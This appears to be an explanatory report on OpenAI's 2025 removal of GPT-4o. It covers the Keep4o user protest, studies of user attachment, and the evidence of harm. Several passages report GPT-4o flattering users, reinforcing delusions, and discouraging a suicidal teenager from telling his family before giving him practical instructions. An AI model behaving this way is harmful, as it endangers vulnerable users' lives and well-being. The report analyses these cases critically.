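OpenAI made so many changes in eight days that nobody outside the company can tell which ones calmed people down. It promised GPT-4o's return and higher limits on the first full day but took another week to adjust GPT-5's tone, which suggests it thought the complaints about tone were less urgent.

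### What Altman conceded

On 11 August, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He added in brackets that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake".

In that sentence, Altman admitted that it was a mistake to remove models suddenly when users relied on them in their workflows. This reliance might be called instrumental dependency, meaning that people have built work or routines around how a model behaves. He didn't say that OpenAI had been wrong to separate people from a companion. When he discussed relational attachment, an emotional bond with a model treated as a friend, partner or confidant, he mostly listed worries.

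Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quoted much of that list. Altman said a small percentage of users could not distinguish reality from fiction or role-play, and that OpenAI did not want its models to reinforce a fragile person's delusions. He thought it fairly clear what to do in such extreme cases, but was more concerned about subtler ones, such as people who think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT and don't realise it is nudging them away from their longer-term well-being. He also said he felt "uneasy" imagining a future in which many people trusted ChatGPT with their most important decisions.

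OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o for Plus users by then, so Altman was expressing doubts about a kind of reliance that his company had just agreed to keep supporting. He tried to reconcile these positions by saying that OpenAI should treat adults as adults while taking responsibility for the risks its technology creates. He saw no problem with users relying on ChatGPT if their lives were getting better by their own standards.

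Altman was blunter about the launch at a dinner with reporters on 14 August. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he said, according to The Verge, as quoted in Roytburg (2025), *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. He said OpenAI had learned "a lesson" about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, the company had assumed that almost everyone would be pleased with a better model and had not considered the relationships some people had formed with the old one. When asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o himself, Altman said he "had not an ounce of that."

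He also played down the number of people involved, telling the reporters that "way under" 1 percent of users had what he considered an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. One percent of the service's 700 million weekly users would be seven million people, so a share well below that could still be a great many. He didn't explain how OpenAI had arrived at the estimate.

### Did subscribers leave?

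OpenAI has published no count of people who cancelled their subscriptions over GPT-4o. Ticong reported that several users announced on Reddit that they had cancelled, but a handful of posts can't show how common this was, and some of those users may have resubscribed when the model returned.

The figures the company did release point to growth. Four days after the launch, Turley told Heath that ChatGPT's usage was growing well and in line with expectations. Altman told the reporters at dinner that revenue from the API had roughly doubled in the first 48 hours. Neither figure is much evidence about subscribers who wanted GPT-4o, because the first combines them with hundreds of millions of other users and the second comes from developers, who had never lost the old models.

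Outside data doesn't help either. *ChatGPT hits a soft patch*, from the analytics company Apptopia, reports that the number of daily users of ChatGPT's mobile app levelled off in early September 2025, after two years of strong growth. That was about a month after the protest, when GPT-4o was already back for paying users, and nothing in the data connects the plateau to GPT-4o. The data also covers daily use rather than subscriptions.

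OpenAI may well have seen cancellations that it kept private, but Altman promised the model back on the second day, before a mass loss of customers would have had much time to show up in revenue. Heath asked Turley why OpenAI would pay to run an old model if its numbers were not falling. Turley answered that a good product has to serve both average users and the most demanding ones, and that chasing short-term metrics usually ruins it. He added that usage data might not show how power users felt, so the company also had to spend time where they gathered. In August 2025 that meant Reddit and X, where a small share of users could reach Altman within a day.

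## Why did users object, and what did they ask for?

Much of the evidence about why users objected to losing GPT-4o comes from three studies of public posts, mostly on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined English posts from the first nine days of the protest. Wu followed the Keep4o hashtag for eight months in 38 languages. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English posts from the two days after OpenAI removed the model. In all three samples, people wrote about losing a companion more often than about losing a work tool. Many also objected to having had no say in the decision.

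| | Lai | Wu | Naito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,482 | 61,846 | 150 |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 | Not given |
| Dates | 6–14 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 to 31 March 2026 | 8–9 August 2025 |
| Languages | English | 38 | Japanese and English |
| Search | The #keep4o hashtag, including replies | The #keep4o hashtag, original posts only | Terms such as "4o" and "gpt4o" |
| Coders | Two people | GPT-4o mini | One person and GPT-5 Thinking |

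### Companionship, work and style

For Lai's study, two researchers read all 1,482 posts, drew up ten labels from what they found, and checked each post against them. About 13 percent of the posts (192) showed instrumental dependency, 27 percent (402) relational attachment, and 6.3 percent (93) both. Most posts (59 percent) received none of the labels.

One user who ran a creative business described GPT-4o as a partner and its sudden loss as a huge blow. Others mourned companions they had named. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," meaning that Rui was no longer the same friend when the app ran a different model.

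The 13 percent figure overstates how much of the protest was about work. Most of the posts it counts, 143 of them, were labeled "personal relevance", which the coders used for posts about feeling valued, validated and understood. The label for productivity and automation covers 55 posts, or 3.7 percent of the sample.

The count also doesn't match the paper's stated method. Lai writes that a post counted towards a label only if both coders had assigned it. But the paper reports "personal relevance" in 9.6 percent of posts, which is the first coder's rate, while the second coder assigned it to only 4.3 percent. On the second coder's labels, instrumental dependency could reach 7 percent at most. Relational attachment would shrink too, but one of its labels, for treating the model as a companion, would still cover nearly 17 percent of posts. Attachment is therefore more common than work-related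 reliance on either coder's labels.

Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model people were defending, to sort posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 61,846 posts, 57,419 were clear enough to classify, and 22,879 of those gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards at most two reasons.

Trust and the continuity of a relationship were the most common reason, appearing in 37 percent of the posts that gave one. GPT-4o's conversational style and the quality of its answers appeared in 31 percent, users' rights and legitimate expectations in 29 percent, the lack of an equal replacement in 28 percent, and broader social or ethical value in 25 percent. Personal support with work, study or daily life, including a shared history of working together, appeared in only 11 percent.

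A person can prefer the way a model writes without depending on it or loving it. Some of the people in Lai's sample found GPT-5 less creative and less pleasant to deal with, and one wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." But style and attachment often went together. In Wu's data, 42 percent of the posts that praised GPT-4o's style also cited trust or a relationship.

Work and attachment also overlapped. Nearly half of the posts that Lai counted as instrumental were also relational, and 63 percent of the posts in Wu's data that mentioned personal support also mentioned trust or a relationship. Some of this overlap comes from how the categories are defined, since "personal relevance" is close to affection and Wu's "personal support" includes help with health and recovery. But it also makes sense that someone who drafts a novel with the same model every evening comes to rely on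 it both practically and emotionally. That person might still object to a new model that writes equally good chapters.

Naito found the highest rates of attachment, and a large difference between languages. Emotional attachment or dependency appeared in 58 of 74 Japanese posts (78 percent) and 29 of 76 English posts (38 percent). The odds that a post expressed attachment were almost six times as high in Japanese (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 12.1). Only five English posts and one Japanese post compared the models' performance. English speakers posted more insults, more criticism of OpenAI's conduct, and many more jokes and memes that fitted no category.

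Naito attributes the difference to culture, citing a well-known psychological theory that East Asians tend to define themselves through their relationships and Westerners through their independence. The data don't test this explanation. The difference could also arise because Japanese and English speakers use X differently, or because the search for "4o" found posts by different kinds of people in each language.

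The coding may also have widened the gap. Naito was the only human coder and made the final decision on every disagreement with the second coder, the language model GPT-5 Thinking. The coding rule assigned ambiguous posts to the more emotional category, and difficult posts in Japanese more often had an ambiguous emotional tone.

Naito reports that the two coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. But Naito also reports 27 disagreements over 150 posts. That is 82 percent raw agreement, and kappa has to be lower than that. Given how the posts were spread across the six categories, it would be about 0.70. This is still respectable, and coding errors are unlikely to explain all of a gap of 40 percentage points. However, the sample has only 150 posts and Naito doesn't describe drawing them at random, so the 78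 percent is a poor estimate of how Japanese users in general reacted.

Attachment appears in 58 percent of Naito's posts, 27 percent of Lai's and, as a stated reason, about 15 percent of the posts that Wu could classify. Much of the difference between the three studies comes from their definitions. Naito counted any post that described the model as a kind of person with feeling behind it, whereas Wu counted a relationship only when the writer used it as an argument for keeping GPT-4o. Wu's sample also continues through months of argument over other things OpenAI did, when fewer people may have been writing about fresh grief.

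### Being forced to switch

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate.

Psychologists call this response reactance, a theory that Jack Brehm set out in 1966. People value being free to choose, and when someone threatens or removes a choice, they want it back. *Exploring college students’ resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*, which applies the theory to students required to use exercise apps, describes how a person first perceives a threat to their freedom, then responds with anger and hostile thoughts about whoever is responsible. The lost option can also become more attractive. *Unveiling the effects of consumers' psychological distance on their reactance*, a study of restaurant visits under COVID-19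 restrictions, notes that people value a freedom more when they feel it is threatened.

If this happened with GPT-4o, the removal caused some of the devotion in the August posts. A person who had used the model contentedly but without much thought in July might have sincerely called it irreplaceable on 8 August. Posts from a campaign that began with the removal can't be used to distinguish earlier attachment from attachment the removal caused, because they don't record how the same people felt before.

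Lai tested a narrower prediction, that people who described a loss of choice would be more likely to protest in the language of rights. The test scored each post for "choice deprivation" on a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0: no mention of a loss of choice.
- 1: a sudden change, with phrases such as "without warning".
- 2: an explicit loss of choice, such as "no option" or "can't choose".
- 3: coercion, such as "forced", "dictated" or "removed without consent".

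A computer program searched each post for such phrases and gave it the highest score of any phrase it matched. The program then used separate word lists to check for protests about rights, with words such as "democracy", "voice" and "user control", and protests about relationships, with words such as "grief", "betrayal" and "soul".

Of the posts that scored 2 or 3, which described an explicit or forced loss of choice, 30.6 percent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the rest. Rights language was thus about twice as common in the higher-scoring posts (risk ratio 2.05, 95 percent confidence interval 1.42 to 2.97). For relational language, the ratio was 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96), which is compatible with no difference.

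Only 72 posts scored 2 or 3, however, and splitting them up changes the picture:

| Choice-deprivation score | Posts | Posts using rights language | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,410 | about 210 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 41 | about 6 | 14.6% |
| 3 | 31 | about 16 | 51.6% |

People who wrote that they had "no option" used the language of rights no more often than everyone else. The risk ratio of 2.05 comes entirely from the 31 posts with the harshest wording. About 16 of them used rights language, compared with about five expected at the ordinary rate of 15 percent, so the ratio depends on about 11 extra posts.

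Eleven posts is a small number in this sample, where the ten busiest accounts wrote 416 posts in total and one account wrote 79. One person could have written all 11. The paper doesn't report how many people wrote the 31 posts, and the confidence interval assumes that every post is independent. Lai calls the jump at the top of the scale "suggestive rather than definitive", but the evidence may be weaker than that.

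The word lists also overlap. "Consent" is an example on the rights list, and "removed without consent" is an example of coercion, so a post containing that phrase would match both and automatically strengthen the association. When Lai compared the scale with labels that the two human coders had agreed on, it had caught only about one in ten of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, so hundreds of these posts were left in the comparison group.

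Those human labels are more informative than the test. Judging by the paper's error rates, the coders found some loss of choice in about 670 posts, or 45 percent of the sample. By that count, loss of choice was a more common grievance than attachment or dependence. The coders found rights language much less often, in about 15 percent of posts.

All this fits reactance reasonably well, since people clearly resented the imposition and demanded the option back. It is weaker evidence for Lai's further conclusion that coercion turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. People who already think about software in terms of rights are also more likely to describe an update as "forced", and we can't tell from posts collected after the event which came first.

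### What users asked for

Wu found an explicit demand in 27,560 posts, or 48 percent of those clear enough to classify. Many posts made more than one demand, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| Platform accountability: OpenAI should explain major changes, answer users and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
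| An end to routing, restrictions and other interventions in how the model behaved | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to portrayals of users as addicted or delusional | 13% |
| Respect for the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| A fair transition, with notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use, for example through open weights | 3.5% |
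| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

Posts in the Keep4o campaign demanded accountability more often than they demanded GPT-4o. Only 5,132 posts asked just for access, while 15,947 made other demands without asking for it. This is partly because Wu coded only the body of each post, so a post that complained about OpenAI's silence and added "#keep4o" counted as demanding accountability but not access. Every post in the sample carried that hashtag, which is itself a demand to keep the model. The 42 percent counted as demanding access is therefore better read as the share that stated the demand in the body of the post.

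The sample also covers events after the August removal. That September, OpenAI was routing some emotional conversations to other models, so people who had GPT-4o back in their menu could still object that they weren't always talking to it. This helps explain why a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed such interventions. From late January 2026, people were also reacting to the announcement of the final retirement.

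Users' arguments varied with what they asked for. Those who asked for access cited relationships and users' rights equally often, each in about 25 percent of posts. Those who demanded accountability cited rights in 38 percent of posts and a relationship in only 9 percent. Nearly half of the people who asked for a fair transition argued that OpenAI had no adequate replacement, which suggests that a longer notice period alone would not have satisfied them.

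OpenAI could meet some of the users' demands and still retire GPT-4o. It could explain its decisions, answer complaints, stop staff from mocking users and give months of notice. The core demand was for continued access, which OpenAI could not provide while retiring the model. Demands for more control over the choice of model fall in between, since a menu with several good options might satisfy some of those users even without GPT-4o.

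The size of each group is uncertain because Wu had not finished checking the coding. The only results so far are for the reasons people gave. Five language models and one human researcher each coded the same 200 posts. For the six main reasons, agreement between the human and the majority of the models was moderate to good, with kappa ranging from 0.52 for personal support to 0.80 for the lack of an equal replacement. Wu had not yet run the same tests on the demands or the main topics of posts, so the four-point gap between accountability and access could easily disappear with a different coder. The gap between access, at 42 percent, and preservation, at 3.5 percent, is much less likely to disappear.

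### Why so many protested instead of leaving

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a company or other organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, makes people more inclined to try to improve it before leaving. Customers in an ordinary competitive market mostly use exit, by switching to a competitor.

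Only 1,331 posts under the Keep4o hashtag, or 2.3 percent of those that Wu could classify, were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o or ways of switching. In the same data, users argued that nothing else was an equal replacement in 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Lai likewise found few accounts of people moving to another service.

The most obvious reason users complained rather than left is that leaving could not bring GPT-4o back. Only OpenAI and its resellers offered the model, so customers who moved to Google or Anthropic would lose it too. People could have kept using it through the API, but that took some technical skill and meant leaving behind the memories and conversations in their ChatGPT accounts. Subscribers who stayed and complained at least had a chance of getting the model back in ChatGPT.

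Another reason, according to Lai, is that people in the Keep4o campaign tended to believe their companions existed only in GPT-4o. To Rui's user, a "Rui" on a rival company's model would have seemed like a different companion with the same name. In contrast, when the makers of Soulmate, a companion app, shut it down, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, which makes sense if they believed that a companion consists of a personality and some shared memories.

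People who left would also have lost everything else they used ChatGPT for. Wu points to earlier research on how the data people have put into an online service can lock them in. A subscriber with a year of saved chats, memories and habits would have had to give them up to punish OpenAI for changing one part of the product.

Complaining, by contrast, was free, and users could address the person in charge. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 231 went to Altman's account and 60 to OpenAI's. Altman's promise on the second day showed everyone watching that complaints worked. Hirschman's theory suggests that complaining works best when a company also fears that customers will leave, and Ticong reported that some users did both by announcing their cancellations in public.

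The evidence that few people left is weaker than the evidence that many complained. OpenAI's growth figures don't show how many users left, because new users can offset departures. The same is true of Altman's remark a week after the launch, quoted by Futurism, that ChatGPT was reaching "a new high of users every day". Posts are no better as a measure, because someone who quietly cancelled on 8 August and started using Claude had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. The 2.3 percent therefore reflects what campaigners talked about and is weak evidence of how many other users left.

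### Who is missing from the hashtag

Users who didn't notice the switch to GPT-5, or were pleased with it, had no reason to post "#keep4o", so samples collected by that hashtag can show what objectors wrote but not what share of users objected. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *What Obsession?*, OpenAI's Nick Turley said that some Reddit commenters loved GPT-4o and others insisted that GPT-5 was better. He found the comments interesting for "just how polarized users can be".

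A larger sample doesn't solve this. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of twenty years of research presented at a leading conference on social media, notes that researchers with large datasets still have to specify whose behaviour they are observing. Wu's sample has more than 40 times as many posts as Lai's, but both contain people who chose to join the same campaign. Wu's 6,270 accounts wrote almost ten posts each on average. In Lai's sample, more than half of the accounts posted only once, so the percentages give much more weight to a few busy campaigners than to the majority of participants.

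The hashtag's wording may also have skewed which grievances appeared under it. People who felt that OpenAI had killed a friend had an obvious reason to post under "keep 4o", while a programmer annoyed about usage limits or a broken workflow might have complained without using the hashtag. Goldman reported both kinds of complaint in the first week, from users who had lost therapists, friends and romantic partners and from developers who found that performance had got worse.

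*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) provides a check from outside the campaign, using 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 Reddit communities devoted to AI companies and their products. The researchers used language models to identify which AI models each post mentioned and to classify its tone as positive, neutral or negative. On a sample of 150 posts, the tone classifications matched the majority view of three human readers fairly well, with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

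The team compared equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points, the worst result for any OpenAI release in the study. Complaints about removed features, forced upgrades, declining performance and inconsistent behaviour grew the most. In the posts the researchers read closely, some people said they had lost a familiar companion, while others described broken writing and coding workflows.

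The backlash extended well beyond Keep4o, and forced change was a common complaint outside the hashtag too. Work also seems to have been a more prominent topic on Reddit than under the hashtag, though Rahimzadeh and colleagues don't give separate totals for work and companionship. Sentiment partly recovered when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. By then GPT-4o had been back in subscribers' menus for three months, so the recovery could reflect the better model, the restored choice or the passage of time.

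To avoid confusion about which model a post was judging, this study's comparison before and after each release used only posts that mentioned a single model. That would exclude posts saying GPT-4o was better than GPT-5, which was the protest's central argument. Regular posters in AI forums are also likely to be more technical and more engaged than the average ChatGPT user. The negative reaction to GPT-5 was milder than the reaction to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Negative posts rose by 16 points after R1's release, largely because so many new people tried to use it and couldn't get through.

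To find out what most users felt, researchers would have to choose people before looking at what they wrote. *#Bigbirds Never Die* (2013), a study of hashtags that arose during the 2012 American presidential debates, partly did this by tracking a fixed group of people who had tweeted heavily during the debates, including those who never used a given hashtag. A similar study of GPT-4o would take a random sample of people using the model in July 2025 and record how many complained, cancelled, switched back when they could, or carried on with GPT-5. Outside researchers can't draw that sample from X or Reddit, but OpenAI could draw it from its own records.

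## How many people depended on GPT-4o, and did it harm them?

OpenAI has published figures for how many people chose GPT-4o and how many seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, but neither figure measures how many people depended on GPT-4o. Evidence about the model's effects comes mostly from individual cases. Some families blame GPT-4o for a relative's death, while some users credit it with keeping them alive.

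### What the published figures count

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, it wrote that "only 0.1%" of users were still choosing the model each day. The press figure of 800,000 people is 0.1% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users, which is the more natural reading, the number was below 800,000, because fewer people use ChatGPT in a day than in a week.

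Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, arrived at about 100,000 people by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. That assumption is slightly too low for a service with 800 million weekly users. Each of them used ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so the daily average was at least about 114 million. The 0.1 percent of daily users who chose GPT-4o therefore numbered between 114,000 and 800,000, or 400,000 if half the weekly users opened ChatGPT on a typical day. The Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima said the 0.1 percent could mean "hundreds of thousands of people", and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

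All of these people were paying users, because OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o for free users. If one ChatGPT user in twenty had a paid plan (an invented share), about 2 percent of paying users chose GPT-4o each day. These users had to select it in a submenu for every new chat, so few could have used it by accident.

Choosing GPT-4o every day suggests a habit, but the user could be a novelist who prefers its prose or a widow who talks to it each night as a companion. The daily-use figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once a week, free users who lost access in August 2025, and anyone who had stopped using it since then. It doesn't measure how many people depended on the model when it was still the default.

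OpenAI's other estimates come from its October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. They cover everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week, whichever model answered, at a time when GPT-5 was the default. Platformer used a base of 800 million weekly users to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

| OpenAI's estimate | People | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
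| 0.15% | 1.2 million | Weekly users showing potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
| 0.07% | 560,000 | Weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| 0.15% | 1.2 million | Weekly users whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent |

The same person can appear in more than one row. The estimates are also uncertain because when a condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 100 people in a million are psychotic, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 600 people, or 0.06 percent, when the true rate was 0.01 percent. A detector can also miss people, so the estimates could be too high or too low. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

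Even a perfect count of users with psychosis would not show how many became ill because of ChatGPT, since people also develop psychosis without chatbots. Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, citing studies suggesting that 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range estimates how many people might be vulnerable to a flattering chatbot, and most of them will never have a crisis.

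The same measurement is missing for spring 2025, when nearly all ChatGPT users were talking to GPT-4o. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Without that baseline, outsiders can't tell whether rates of attachment or psychosis among users were higher before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o than after.

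### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had studied emotional reliance on ChatGPT in late 2024. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) focused on people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. A short survey received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from randomly selected voice users and 1,743 from "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

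Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups didn't. Both groups seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress about them. So nine months before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI had some evidence that changing a model's personality could upset people. The survey can't show how common such distress was among ChatGPT users, because people chose whether to answer a pop-up.

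The researchers also ran automated classifiers over conversations to detect signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. For a few, particular signs appeared in more than half of their conversations, which an average across all users would barely show.

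The second study was a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Participants agreed to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. This made nine groups of roughly 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

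People who spent more time with GPT-4o ended the month worse off on all four measures. After adjusting for each person's starting level, the regression coefficient for daily time was 0.10 for emotional dependence, 0.04 for problematic use, 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for contact with others. All four associations were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

The trial does not show that heavy use caused the decline, because the researchers randomised how people talked to GPT-4o and what they talked about, but not how long they talked. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't remove an effect like that. Talking to GPT-4o may also have taken up time people would have spent with friends, and both could have happened to the same person in the same month.

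On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could account for both changes, since the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

People randomly assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those assigned text, so the design affected use. But for the same amount of use, voice users reported less loneliness and dependence than text users. That comparison is harder to interpret because the voice changed how long people used the chatbot. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a more human-sounding chatbot must create more dependence.

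The trial has two further limits as evidence about the people who protested or were harmed. First, participants averaged only 5.32 minutes of use a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people in crisis who talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. Second, Fang and colleagues published their results on 25 March 2025, two days before OpenAI announced the sycophantic March update, so nobody in the trial used the version of GPT-4o that most users later wanted back.

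### The evidence of harm

OpenAI's own statements are the strongest evidence that GPT-4o had a dangerous fault, since the company had reason to play it down. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, admitted that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but called such cases rare. Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained that parts of a model's safety training can weaken over a long exchange. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

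In a livestream in late October, Altman went further than saying that GPT-4o had failed to recognise delusions. He said it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He gave no number and was speaking informally, but it would have been odd for him to exaggerate the harm while promising, in the same session, to keep the model available to paying adults for the time being.

The most carefully documented cases come from the New York Times, where Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported on nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had signed up in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and in its last messages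 before his death in April it gave him practical instructions. Other users came to believe that they lived in a simulation or had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the internet.

Fifty cases can't show how common harm was. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so many people in crisis would have been talking to it even if it had never made anyone worse. What the chatbot wrote is better evidence than the number of cases. Telling a suicidal teenager to keep his plans from his parents is wrong, whatever else was happening in his life. His death may still have had several causes, and the transcripts can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT.

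Lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence, because courts can compel OpenAI to produce internal records and can question witnesses under oath, but for now they mostly consist of allegations. Press articles in early 2026, including Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), reported that a California judge had joined 13 cases. The written order of 3 February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lists only 12. The plaintiffs' lawyers had included a thirteenth, Knowlton, in a spreadsheet emailed to the court, but the judge left it out for lack of proper notice.

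Seven plaintiffs or families had asked for the coordination. Four of their cases concern people who died, and living users brought the other three. Their lawyers argued that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create psychological dependency through its memory, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability, and failed to test it properly or warn customers. OpenAI supported the request to handle the cases together, while Raine's family opposed it. The order grouped the cases for efficiency and paused them until a new judge could take over. It didn't decide whether any of the allegations were true.

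The proceeding has grown since. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* (2026) reports that California's Judicial Council placed the cases in San Francisco. The organisation, which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits there in October. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site The San Francisco Focal. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared that day, it was still an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

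Eight state attorneys general also announced separate suits on 14 October, with large passages in common (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits concern ChatGPT more broadly, and some of the newer private claims may involve later models, so the rising number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the harm GPT-4o did.

The largest collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for victims, which told the Wall Street Journal that it had compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and that most involved GPT-4o. This collection is also the hardest to interpret, because people who contact such a group have already decided that a chatbot played a part, and because GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot for well over a year. In a March 2025 survey that the plaintiffs' lawyers cite, about 72 percent of people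 who used any chatbot had used ChatGPT. Most of the cases would therefore probably involve GPT-4o even if it were no more dangerous than its competitors. To show that it was worse, researchers would need to compare cases per user, or per hour of conversation, across several models.

Together, the admissions and the transcripts make it very likely that GPT-4o harmed some vulnerable people. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many, or how much of the harm another chatbot would also have caused.

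### Evidence that GPT-4o helped, and that losing it hurt

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025. He also credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and mend his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, said a persona she called Jayce had made her more confident and alive. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the final retirement.

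Estrella's conversation took place in April, the same month Raine died. OpenAI ran more than one version of GPT-4o that month, so the two may have used different versions. But one model could plausibly have produced both conversations. A chatbot that stays with a distressed person at any hour and affirms what they feel may calm someone who is wavering and strengthen someone else's resolve.

Accounts of being helped by GPT-4o have much the same weaknesses as the collections of harmful cases. Estrella can't know what would have happened that night without it, and people who got nothing from it had no reason to contact a reporter. Someone slipping into a delusion may also sincerely report feeling better than ever, so a grateful account doesn't rule out Altman's worry that ChatGPT makes some people feel better while harming them in the longer term. But there is no good reason to dismiss Estrella's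 account while accepting a plaintiff's.

Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially ostracised or neurodivergent people could practise social skills with a friendly chatbot, or use it much like a journal. In a trial, Woebot, a chatbot built to deliver therapy, reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. That result supports the idea that talking to a chatbot can help, but GPT-4o was neither designed nor tested for therapy.

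The evidence on distress after the removal is even thinner. Lampret predicted that losing GPT-4o could lead some users to suicide. Johnson expected psychologically healthy people to cope but thought others might grieve much as they would for a friend. Both were informed guesses made before the February retirement took effect. The studies of Keep4o posts recorded plenty of grief, but no one can tell from a post whether its writer felt better a week later or needed treatment.

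A good clinical study would have measured the same people's mood, sleep and suicidal thoughts before OpenAI removed GPT-4o and for some months afterwards, alongside similar people who had used another model. Neither the Keep4o studies nor the OpenAI and MIT trial did this. Protest posts mix the pain of losing a companion with an illness that the companion had been hiding or making worse, and such a study could also have separated the two.

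### Were the successors colder?

Users said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same scripted user messages. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten messages each. Eight were about mental health problems such as grief and panic attacks, and six were about companionship, with users such as a lonely retiree and a teenager looking for an AI friend. Each model went through every script five times, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 answers.

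Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including "crisis detection" (recognising signs of danger and responding properly) and "advice safety" (avoiding harmful advice and leaving some matters to professionals).

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
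| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Boundaries between human and AI | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

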